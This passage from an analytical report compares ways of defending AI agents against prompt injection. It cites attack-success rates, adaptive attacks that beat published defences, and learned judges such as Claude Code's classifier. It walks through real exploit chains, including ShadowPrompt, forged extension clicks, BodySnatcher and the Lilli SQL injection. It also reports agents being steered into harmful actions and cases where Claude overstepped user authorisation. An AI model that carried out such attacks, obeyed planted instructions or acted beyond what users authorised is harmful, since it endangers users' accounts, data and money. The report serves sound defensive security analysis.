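| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
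| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the closest available figures for both companies are for older models. Google's are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are well behind its current Gemini 4.

The trend favours the advocates of training. In OpenAI's indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra, which came out less than two months after the GPT-Red paper. In a second test, which used the 1,810 recorded attacks, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The security company Gray Swan ran this test, so it is more independent, but the attacks came from contests earlier in the year, so the attackers could not adapt to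 Astra.

No single number describes a model's robustness to prompt injection, which depends as much on the setting as on the type of attack. Results against direct injection are a poor guide to how agents will perform. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, a gap that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also pointed out. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

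The figures also weaken the claim that good training reaches every deployment. Each deployment gets whichever model its operator pays for. At the October launch, ChatGPT's paying users got GPT-6 Sol and its free users got GPT-6 Luna. If the September and October tests are comparable, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against Luna.

A low attack success rate on a familiar test may also fail to carry over to a new one. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information and approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted over 96% of indirect injections in the regular tests, followed the board's instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would fail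 in everyday use. Astra never followed the instructions, which again shows how quickly the models are improving. But before OpenAI built the test, an operator looking at the regular results would have had little warning about Sol.

Anthropic's progress has been uneven. It reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. These claims can both be true, since Anthropic's summary places Mythos 5 between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety. In coding, Fable 5's 0.41% was a clear improvement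 on Opus 4.8's 2.09%, which suggests that the decline was relative to Mythos Preview.

### When attackers adapt

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on the model comes from the laboratories' own staff. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it. Most of these methods were automated, used feedback from the defended system and had ample computing power. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

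The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero, but the adaptive attackers achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

Two of the defences only change the text the model receives. One marks which parts to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, which trains the model on planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker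 who didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time against one who did.

These results show that a low rate against fixed attacks is nearly worthless as evidence, but they are less decisive about training in general. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail at all, not how much effort it took to defeat. Their search for attacks on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may never see. The training-based defences they tested had also learned from attacks prepared in advance. GPT-Red, which came nine months after their study, keeps adapting its attacks to the defenders. This is much closer to the kind of training that they say has worked for images.

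They also found that people were still better attackers than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. By July 2026, OpenAI had the opposite result. In its replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A rate measured with human attackers may therefore understate how often a well-funded attacker could now succeed.

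### Results from public contests

That contest is still the most detailed public comparison of models under attack. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. A successful attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Participants could see the whole conversation before the agent read their text, and they knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn with the agent. An attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

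Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates were more closely related to a model's family and training than to its general ability, whose correlation with attack success was weak and statistically insignificant. This supports the case for model-side defence insofar as deliberate training makes a real difference, but it does not suggest that models will become robust simply by becoming more capable.

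Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one worked in every scenario. The 0.5% is an average over all attempts, including those by beginners, while an attacker with a particular goal needs only one attack that works.

The contest also exposed a disadvantage of putting the defence in a model that many products share. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models. Every product built on a model benefits from its good training but also inherits any weakness the training missed, so an attacker who finds that weakness can use it against all of them. Two badly configured servers are less likely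 to share a flaw. Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that agents need defences in the surrounding system as well as robust models.

Replaying the same attacks also gives a rough measure of Google's progress. They succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Such comparisons may make newer models look more robust than they are, though, because Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve. Gray Swan keeps the test items for the benchmarks on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data.

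The contest is now repeated with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty that targets production agents together with the software around them. The bounty should be closer to what real attackers face than a test of the model alone.

### Small rates and many attempts

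If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, the chance is about 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000, and many attackers can send a thousand emails.

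Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the danger when some situations are much easier to attack than others. For Opus 4.6, a single attempt at the computer-use tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time, from which the formula predicts an 86% chance of success after only ten attempts. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack while others were immune, and repeating an attack that cannot work does not raise the success rate. If half of all scenarios have a 2% success rate and the other half are immune, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario produce at least one success only about 43% of the time.

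The formula understates the danger when attackers learn. In Gray Swan's contest, successes against some models rose sharply once participants found an effective approach and reused it. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. An attack that had already succeeded once against Opus 4.5 was therefore about a hundred times as likely to work as the average attempt.

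Attackers can also practise on a copy of the target, and an operator who counted only attempts on the real system would miss that practice. OpenAI set GPT-Red against a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs had built. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy and then used them on the real machine. It got the agent to reduce an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

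The price cuts were within the rules because the machine allowed prices as low as $0.50. To prevent them, the agent would have had to recognise a bad deal, or somebody would have had to write a stricter pricing rule. The cancelled order is different because ordinary software can check whether the person cancelling an order is the one who placed it.

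## The case for dividing the work between model and system

Defending the vending machine against GPT-Red's attacks required two kinds of check, one that ordinary software can make and one that takes some understanding of prices. Because of this difference, a third group of researchers wants code to enforce every limit that can be written down, a learned model to make the judgements that can't be reduced to rules, and a person to settle what the user meant.

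This position conflicts with the other two. Advocates of containment want to keep language models out of the trusted computing base, but this group deliberately puts one there. Advocates of training want models that withstand any hostile text, which this group considers an unnecessarily hard target.

### A plan that can change

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for dividing the work between model and system. All but one of its authors work at Nvidia. It proposes a design that separates the plan, which describes how the agent will complete a task, from the policy, which states what the agent is allowed to do. Four components handle the plan and the policy.

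| Component | What it works from | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (usually a language model) | The user's request, then reports from the executor | The plan and policy, and any changes to propose |
| Approver (usually a language model) | The proposed plan, policy or change | Whether the proposal is reasonable, or whether to ask the user |
| Executor (usually a language model) | The plan and the results of earlier actions | The next specific action |
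| Policy enforcer (code or a model) | The proposed action and the current policy | Whether the action goes ahead, stops or waits for a person |

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The orchestrator plans the two steps, and its policy might let the agent read only from that service. But the service replies that it has retired the address the agent used. An agent with a fixed plan can only try the same address again. In the Nvidia design, the executor reports the failure, the orchestrator proposes a new address, and the approver decides whether the change still serves the user's request.

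The paper's first claim is that plans and policies must be able to change like this during a task. CaMeL's plan can't change once the task is under way. A planner can include a branch for a failure it foresees, but someone fixing a program doesn't know what the next error will be until they have fixed the current one.

Fixed policies have a similar problem. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's rule for payments requires the recipient to come from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details came from the email. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, the rule allows a doctored price because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

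Xiang and colleagues argue that the benchmarks hide these problems. They cite a count that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, so an agent that never replanned could still complete 94% of them. They also consider the attacks too simple. Most try to trigger one preselected action that looks nothing like the user's task, whereas a real attacker might change a $100 transfer to $1,000.

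This criticism affects the results in *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), which presents a defence that derives a set of valid actions from the user's instructions alone. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0% on InjecAgent, another benchmark that the Nvidia group criticises, with a false positive rate of 1.49%. Those figures don't show how the defence would handle a task whose later steps depend on what the agent finds.

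The claim about fixed plans has some independent support, since they also caused most of CaMeL's failures on Peters-Gill and colleagues' maintenance tasks.

### A smaller job for the model

Allowing the plan to change lets outside text influence it, which CaMeL was built to prevent. The system then needs a way to tell harmless changes from malicious ones. Code can verify that the billing service's new address is well formed, but not that fetching data from it is a sensible way to get last week's sales. This is the reason for the second claim, that some security decisions need a learned model.

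The Nvidia group accepts that an attacker can manipulate such a model, so it proposes restricting what the model sees and may decide. The approver would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, without the web page or email that prompted the change, and would decide only whether to accept it. Developers would then have to make a model robust for a few well-defined judgements instead of for every task and every possible text.

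One of their proposals would help with the installation manual that CaMeL can't easily follow. The agent repeats each instruction it intends to obey, and software traces the words to their source. A strict system blocks any instruction that came from outside, and a more lenient one asks the user. A third option has the agent predict, before opening a page, whether it should contain instructions, as a manual should but a restaurant review shouldn't. The researchers suspect, but haven't shown, that training a model to report instructions faithfully is easier than training it to ignore all the malicious ones. The scheme fails if the model obeys an instruction it didn't report.

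The third claim is that even a perfect model can't resolve some ambiguities on its own. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, the model can't know whether that means those with a deadline tomorrow or those with a certain label. A bug report may ask the reader to run code to reproduce the fault, and the user or their employer should decide whether to run a stranger's code. Xiang and colleagues want agents to ask such questions at the start and learn from the answers, as a new human assistant does.

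They give up the prospect of a formal guarantee. They point out that human assistants fall for phishing emails too, and say the realistic aim is to make low-effort attacks fail and successful ones take a lot of effort. That may be good enough for a shopping agent, but Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to a monitor that is only usually right also applies to the approver.

### Authority depends on context

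Siu, He and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Position: Agent Security Needs Redefinition*. They argue that researchers have been asking whether an action looks harmful and should instead ask whether anyone authorised it. One author reviewed all 45 planted tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and found a plausible legitimate reason for each. For example, a user with a new landlord might need to change the recipient of a recurring payment, but the same change is an attack if the instruction comes from a stranger's document.

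They would check four properties at every step:

- Source authorisation: whether whoever gave the command had the right to give it.
- Task alignment: whether the agent's overall goal is one that somebody authorised.
- Action alignment: whether this particular action serves the goal.
- Data isolation: whether information stays within the boundaries set for it.

The last property can fail long after the original mistake. In one example, a legal research agent learns a sealed witness's identity while helping one lawyer on Monday, then reveals it to a lawyer from another case team on Friday. A benchmark that clears the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this leak.

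On this view, neither of the other two positions is sufficient. A well-aligned model refuses goals it recognises as harmful, but it may still treat text in a document as instructions from its user. Least privilege limits what the agent can do, but it does not determine whether a permitted action suits the current task.

The 45 scenarios are good evidence against filters that judge wording alone, but weaker evidence against training, because models trained on the instruction hierarchy already treat instructions differently depending on who gives them. Siu and colleagues also still need a learned judge, because deciding whether an agent's goal has shifted requires inferring its intentions. They list language-model judges among the existing ways to approximate that check.

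### How Chrome and Claude Code divide the work

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two models in Google's Chrome browser. A planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each one. The critic is shielded from unfiltered web content and sees only metadata about the action.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use, through controls outside both models. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function that is never exposed to web content decides which sites go on each list. The first release tracked only the second list. Fixed code restricts model-generated addresses to known public ones. The user must confirm before the agent visits a banking site or signs in with a saved password. Parker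 gives no error rates for the critic.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a fixed order of checks in "auto mode", now the usual starting mode. With some exceptions, the user's own rules apply first. The agent can then read files and edit them inside the working folder without review. A classifier, itself a language model, reviews nearly everything else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

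The classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent could talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic let the classifier read both the results and the explanations, it caught fewer actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. These findings support the Nvidia group's case for restricting what the judge sees, and Siu and colleagues' point that an action is hard to judge without knowing who asked for it.

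OpenAI's Codex divides the work differently. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent replaces the human only when the working agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer receives the planned action and "recent context", which suggests it has a less restricted view than Claude Code's classifier.

### Whether a learned judge brings the weakness back

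Hiding hostile text from the judge blocks the most direct attack on it, but the agent that proposes the action has still read that text. Xiang and colleagues criticise DRIFT, an earlier defence whose judge also doesn't see the raw text, because adaptive attackers may still steer the agent and mislead the judge. The same could happen to their own approver. Claude Code's classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, lists such files among the places where a planted instruction can persist.

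Shielding the judge also deprives it of evidence. If the user never named a particular computing job, Claude Code's classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The approver in the billing example has the same problem, because the page it isn't allowed to read may be the only proof that the new address is genuine.

A judge can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. Anthropic tested the March version on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The first stage, which is stricter, missed only 6.6% but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

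The alternative to a learned judge is often a person who has tired of reviewing requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that people would refuse harmful requests. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run with the classifier.

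The evidence that the judge helps is weaker for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so the models' training had left almost no attacks for the classifier to block. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of this substantial improvement. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so neither judge was tested against attacks designed to evade it.

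Some attacks contain no sign that a learned judge could detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction did come from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack. A learned judge can therefore reduce how often a system has to rely on those limits, but it can't replace them.

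### Who answers for a failure

When a single component is responsible for the defence, it is fairly clear whose work failed. With several, each party can point to a check that somebody else should have made. Siu and colleagues describe a help-desk agent that believes a forged log entry, changes its goal, makes a user an administrator and stores the result in memory. A check at any of these four steps would have broken the sequence. Having several possible checks is reassuring before an attack, but it makes responsibility harder to assign afterwards.

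Xiang and colleagues' structure records which rule or judgement allowed each action, so investigators can find the weak point. That doesn't settle who had a duty to get the check right, and the vendors' documents leave much of that duty with the customer. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The software may drop a user's instruction not to publish anything when it shortens a long conversation, and the documentation advises adding a fixed rule for a hard guarantee. Red Hat says that companies running Claude's sandboxes on their own machines are responsible for isolation and for protecting credentials. It has an interest in saying this because it helps maintain a product for this purpose.

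Google has defined its responsibility more clearly for Chrome, where it supplies the model, the critic and the browser. It pays up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a breach of the agent's security boundaries, which at least commits it to treating such a breach as its own bug.

### What the exploit chains can test

The Nvidia group deliberately leaves out conventional measures such as sandboxing, so its design doesn't cover a bug in the tool that carries out an approved action. Documented exploit chains are full of such bugs. They can't show how often attacks succeed or how robust future models will be, but they do bear on four points in dispute:

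1. Whether a model that ignored planted instructions would have been enough. The case for model-side defence needs this to be true of most chains. The other two positions expect many in which the model had no instruction to ignore, or the harmful request came from the user.
2. Whether somebody could have written the necessary rule before the task began. Containment depends on this. Those who would divide the work expect cases in which the right rule depended on something the agent learned partway through.
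3. Whether the harmful action looked wrong beside the user's request. If it did, a shielded judge could have caught it. If it looked routine and a flaw in the tool made it harmful, the judge would have approved it.
4. Whether a person had the chance to stop the decisive step, and knew enough to refuse. All three positions send some decisions to the user, and a chain that ran before anyone was asked, or after a careless click, counts against relying on that.

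## Flaws that let an attacker give the agent orders

Some ordinary software flaws let an attacker send messages to an agent as its user or its operator (the company that deploys it). The model receives these messages with the user's or operator's authority, so it will obey them if it follows the instruction hierarchy. Advocates of model-side defence have to explain how training could help in such cases.

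### ShadowPrompt

Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome adds a side-panel assistant that can open and read pages, run scripts and operate websites. Koi, the security company that found the ShadowPrompt attack chain, said the extension had more than three million users. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that the extension works in the user's own browser, so it is logged in wherever the user is.

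Anthropic had let its website send the extension prompts for Claude to carry out, in order to demonstrate the product to new users. An origin allowlist was supposed to block other sites, but it accepted every subdomain of claude.ai instead of only the main site. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHA software from Arkose Labs, which Anthropic uses to tell people from automated visitors. An old version of that software was still on the server, and it had an XSS flaw that the current version lacked.

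The chain had four stages:

1. The user visited a page that the attacker controlled.
2. That page used the XSS flaw to run a script on the Arkose subdomain.
3. The script sent a prompt to the extension, which accepted it because the subdomain was on the allowlist.
4. Claude received the prompt as if the user had typed it and acted with the user's logins.

The user saw nothing and did not have to click or approve anything. In a demonstration, Koi stole an access token for a Google account, which gave lasting access to the account's mail, files and contacts. An attacker could also have exported the user's conversations with Claude or sent email in the user's name.

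The Cloud Security Alliance, which dates the public disclosure to March 2026, notes that the two flaws mattered only in combination. An outsider could use the wide allowlist only through the XSS flaw. Without that allowlist, the same-origin policy would have largely confined the attacker's script to a subdomain that serves puzzles.

Koi reported the chain on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepts these messages only from the exact address of the main site. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still exposed. Koi then reported the XSS flaw to Arkose, which fixed it on the server on 19 February. That fix also protected people who had not updated the extension.

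### Forged clicks from other extensions

After the January fix, the extension checked which site a message came from, but not which script on that site had sent it. Other browser extensions can run scripts inside the pages a user opens, and the browser treats such a script as part of the page. In April 2026 the security company LayerX reported that an extension with no special permissions could exploit this flaw, which became known as ClaudeBleed, to send Claude any instruction. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider, sent email as the user and copied source code from a private repository.

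Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine tasks built into the extension, instead of letting them send free text. Three are practice exercises, three operate the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) calls the restriction a real improvement, but it changed only what a caller could request. Manifold Security, another security company, found that the extension started one of these tasks in response to a click on claude.ai without checking that a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one. The browser already marks clicks that come from scripts, so Manifold's proposed fix is a single line of code.

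Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the extension's default mode and 9.6 when the user had switched on "Act without asking". In the default mode, the forged click loads the task, but Claude reads nothing until the user approves. With "Act without asking" on, Claude starts at once. The second score is higher because the user's approval is the only remaining control between a forged order and the user's mail.

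The lower score may overstate how well approval protects people. Few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command, and a built-in task looks far more innocent, though one that the user never requested might arouse suspicion. The higher score may overstate the harm. LayerX had found that another extension could not see into the side panel where Claude works, so it isn't clear how an attacker confined to the nine tasks would collect what Claude had read.

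Manifold got the same result with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. It classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker writes none of the text that Claude receives. The attacker only forges the user's decision to run a prompt that Anthropic wrote, so training a model on hostile text doesn't help it recognise this attack.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June Anthropic had marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and found that it still had the flaw. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July.

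Manifold also found that the side panel could start in a mode that skips every permission check, with a warning shown only after the session had started. Only the extension could select this mode, so Anthropic classed the report as informative. Manifold worried that a later bug might expose the setting to outsiders, who could then combine it with a forged click to avoid the approval step.

Claude now approves actions it considers safe unless the user turns this off, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026). A classifier checks each action against "what you originally asked for", and separate detectors scan web content for planted instructions. With these safeguards, attacks in Anthropic's tests succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5 and never against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. However, those attacks hid instructions in web content. If an attacker forges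 a task to read the user's mail and the extension records it as the user's request, reading the mail matches that request, and the classifier may allow it.

### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells a platform on which large organisations run IT support and other internal work. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed scripts for tasks such as ordering hardware or filing a support ticket. Employees can also reach it through outside tools such as Slack. The tool authenticates to ServiceNow with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person using the tool to their ServiceNow account.

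When ServiceNow added AI agents to the platform, it also added new connections of this kind. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found two flaws in them. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it against any of them. The connections also matched a person to an account by email address alone. An attacker with the secret could impersonate any employee whose email address they knew, bypassing the organisation's usual login.

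AppOmni describes the risk from these two flaws alone as "relatively minimal". At organisations that let the chatbot hand a conversation to a human, an attacker could have posed as a trusted colleague and asked IT support for a favour. But replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so the attacker would not have seen them, including any questions from suspicious staff.

The agents made the same impersonation far more dangerous. Costello found an internal route by which Virtual Agent could run any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one the organisation had never deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow installed several example agents with the product, and one could create records in any table of the customer's database. Posing as an administrator, Costello asked it to create a user account and give that account the administrator role. He then reset the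 account's password and logged in with full control of the platform. Virtual Agent's scripts would have restricted him to the paths their developers had written, but the agent turned a plain request into the necessary database changes.

The ServiceNow agent asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it assigned the role, but it asked the person in the conversation, who was the attacker. Costello couldn't see these requests but could still answer them.

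AppOmni reported the chain on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents themselves. It says that requiring a second proof of identity when linking accounts would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells security products for ServiceNow and has a commercial interest in saying so.

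The vulnerability is CVE-2025-12420, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) dates its publication to 12 January. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classes the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges and marks exploitation as "none". According to the official description, quoted in TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, an attacker could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". That description covers the full extent of the harm but not how much of it depended on the agents, which AppOmni says was nearly all of it.

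### The instructions behind McKinsey's assistant

An attacker who can edit the operator's standing instructions can give the agent orders without impersonating a user. The security start-up CodeWall reported a flaw that would allow this in Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. Lilli searches the firm's documents and answers questions about them.

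In February 2026 CodeWall used its autonomous attack agent against Lilli, citing McKinsey's public disclosure policy as its permission. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found more than 200 interfaces, 22 of which required no login. One of these 22 saved users' searches in a database. Its programmers had protected the values in each search with parameterised queries but had pasted the field names directly into the query, which created a SQL injection flaw.

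CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and write the whole database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and records of 728,000 files. If this is right, the flaw would have been disastrous even without a language model, unlike BodySnatcher. The same database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that governed how it answered, what it refused and how it cited sources, and this created a danger specific to AI. An attacker could reportedly have changed the prompts with one database command. Lilli might then have given consultants subtly wrong financial advice, or added confidential material to answers that they would paste into documents for clients. CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered a prompt.

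McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the prompts.

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) critically reviews CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts and considers the flaw credible but its claimed scope unproven. CodeWall's post does not separate the data its agent could have reached from the data it retrieved, and McKinsey's statement addresses only actual access, so both accounts could be true. The review also rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, because that depends on how an organisation has set up its database. D'Angelo adds in *McKinsey's Lilli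 Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall never published the exact attack, so outsiders can't confirm it.

CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's security team read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. This makes it less likely that CodeWall invented anything serious. But McKinsey has neither confirmed nor denied that attackers could have rewritten the prompts, so CodeWall is still the only source for that claim.

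### Orders that wait in memory

A CSRF flaw can give an attacker a much smaller foothold, a single note in an assistant's memory. If the interface that saves notes has the flaw, a web page the user visits can add one.

Nothing visible happens at that point. Most CSRF attacks do their harm when the forged request goes through, such as by changing the email address on an account. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that a planted note can have no effect until a later conversation brings it back into the model's context. By then the user has little reason to connect an odd answer with a page they visited a week earlier.

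The evidence for this attack is thinner than for the others. In October 2025 LayerX announced that it had found a CSRF flaw of this kind in ChatGPT, but it withheld the technical details, so readers cannot check the central claim. In LayerX's example, a user asks ChatGPT for a program, and a planted note makes it add lines that fetch further code from the attacker's server. The note is tied to the account, so it still works when the user switches browsers or computers. LayerX considers users of OpenAI's Atlas browser especially exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian based their false payment account scenario on published reports about AI browsers and didn't test it.

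There is better evidence that people want to plant such notes. Microsoft (2026) found many real attempts to do so without CSRF. In these attempts, a website offers a button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which tells it to remember a particular company as the best one to recommend. The visitor clicks the button without knowing what it will add to the assistant's memory. The SearchLeak chain, which is mainly of interest for how the data got out, also used a link to insert a prompt.

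Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend defending memory in both the web application and the agent. The web application should reject forged requests and ask the user before saving anything important. The agent should record who wrote each note, and it shouldn't rely on a note to decide where a payment goes.

### Putting the two questions to these cases

For the model question, the table shows whether the chain would have failed with a model that ignored every instruction in web pages, emails and files but still obeyed its user and operator. We chose this test because a model that never obeyed an attacker would trivially have been safe, but no model can reliably refuse an attacker whose words arrive in exactly the form that the user's would. For Lilli, we assume that the prompts were writable, as CodeWall says.

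| Case | Whose authority the order carried | Would that model have stopped it? | Would a sound control have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | The user's | No | Yes, an exact origin check |
| Forged clicks | The user's | No | Yes, a check that a person made the click |
| BodySnatcher | An administrator's | No | Yes, a second proof of identity when linking accounts |
| Lilli | The operator's | No | Yes, a login requirement and safe handling of field names |
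| Instruction planted in memory through CSRF | The user's, through a saved note | Possibly, if it treated saved notes as content | Yes, a check on where the request came from |
| False fact planted in memory through CSRF | The user's, through a saved note | No | Yes, the same check |

The answers are uniform partly because of how the cases were selected. Each was included because an ordinary flaw let an attacker give the agent orders, so they can't show what share of attacks on agents work this way. But the cases show that ignoring planted instructions isn't always enough. In the Lilli case, better training could have increased the harm, because a model that follows its operator more faithfully would also have followed a forged operator prompt more faithfully.

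The system's advantage comes almost entirely from repairing the ordinary flaw, and containing the model would have helped much less. CaMeL writes its plan from the user's request, so a forged request would produce a valid plan for the attacker's task. FIDES assumes the user's request is trusted, so it would label the attacker's words as trusted. The learned judges in Chrome and Claude Code also compare the agent's actions with what the user appears to want. Each of these designs relies on other software to establish who sent the request, and that software failed here.

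An agent's permissions still affect how much damage an attacker can do after such a failure. Costello's impersonation would have achieved much less if the agent had only been able to write to certain tables.

### Refusing the apparent user

Advocates of model-side defence can reply that a well-trained model doesn't do everything its user asks. It might refuse to export a login token or create an unexplained administrator account, even if the request seemed to come from an authorised user.

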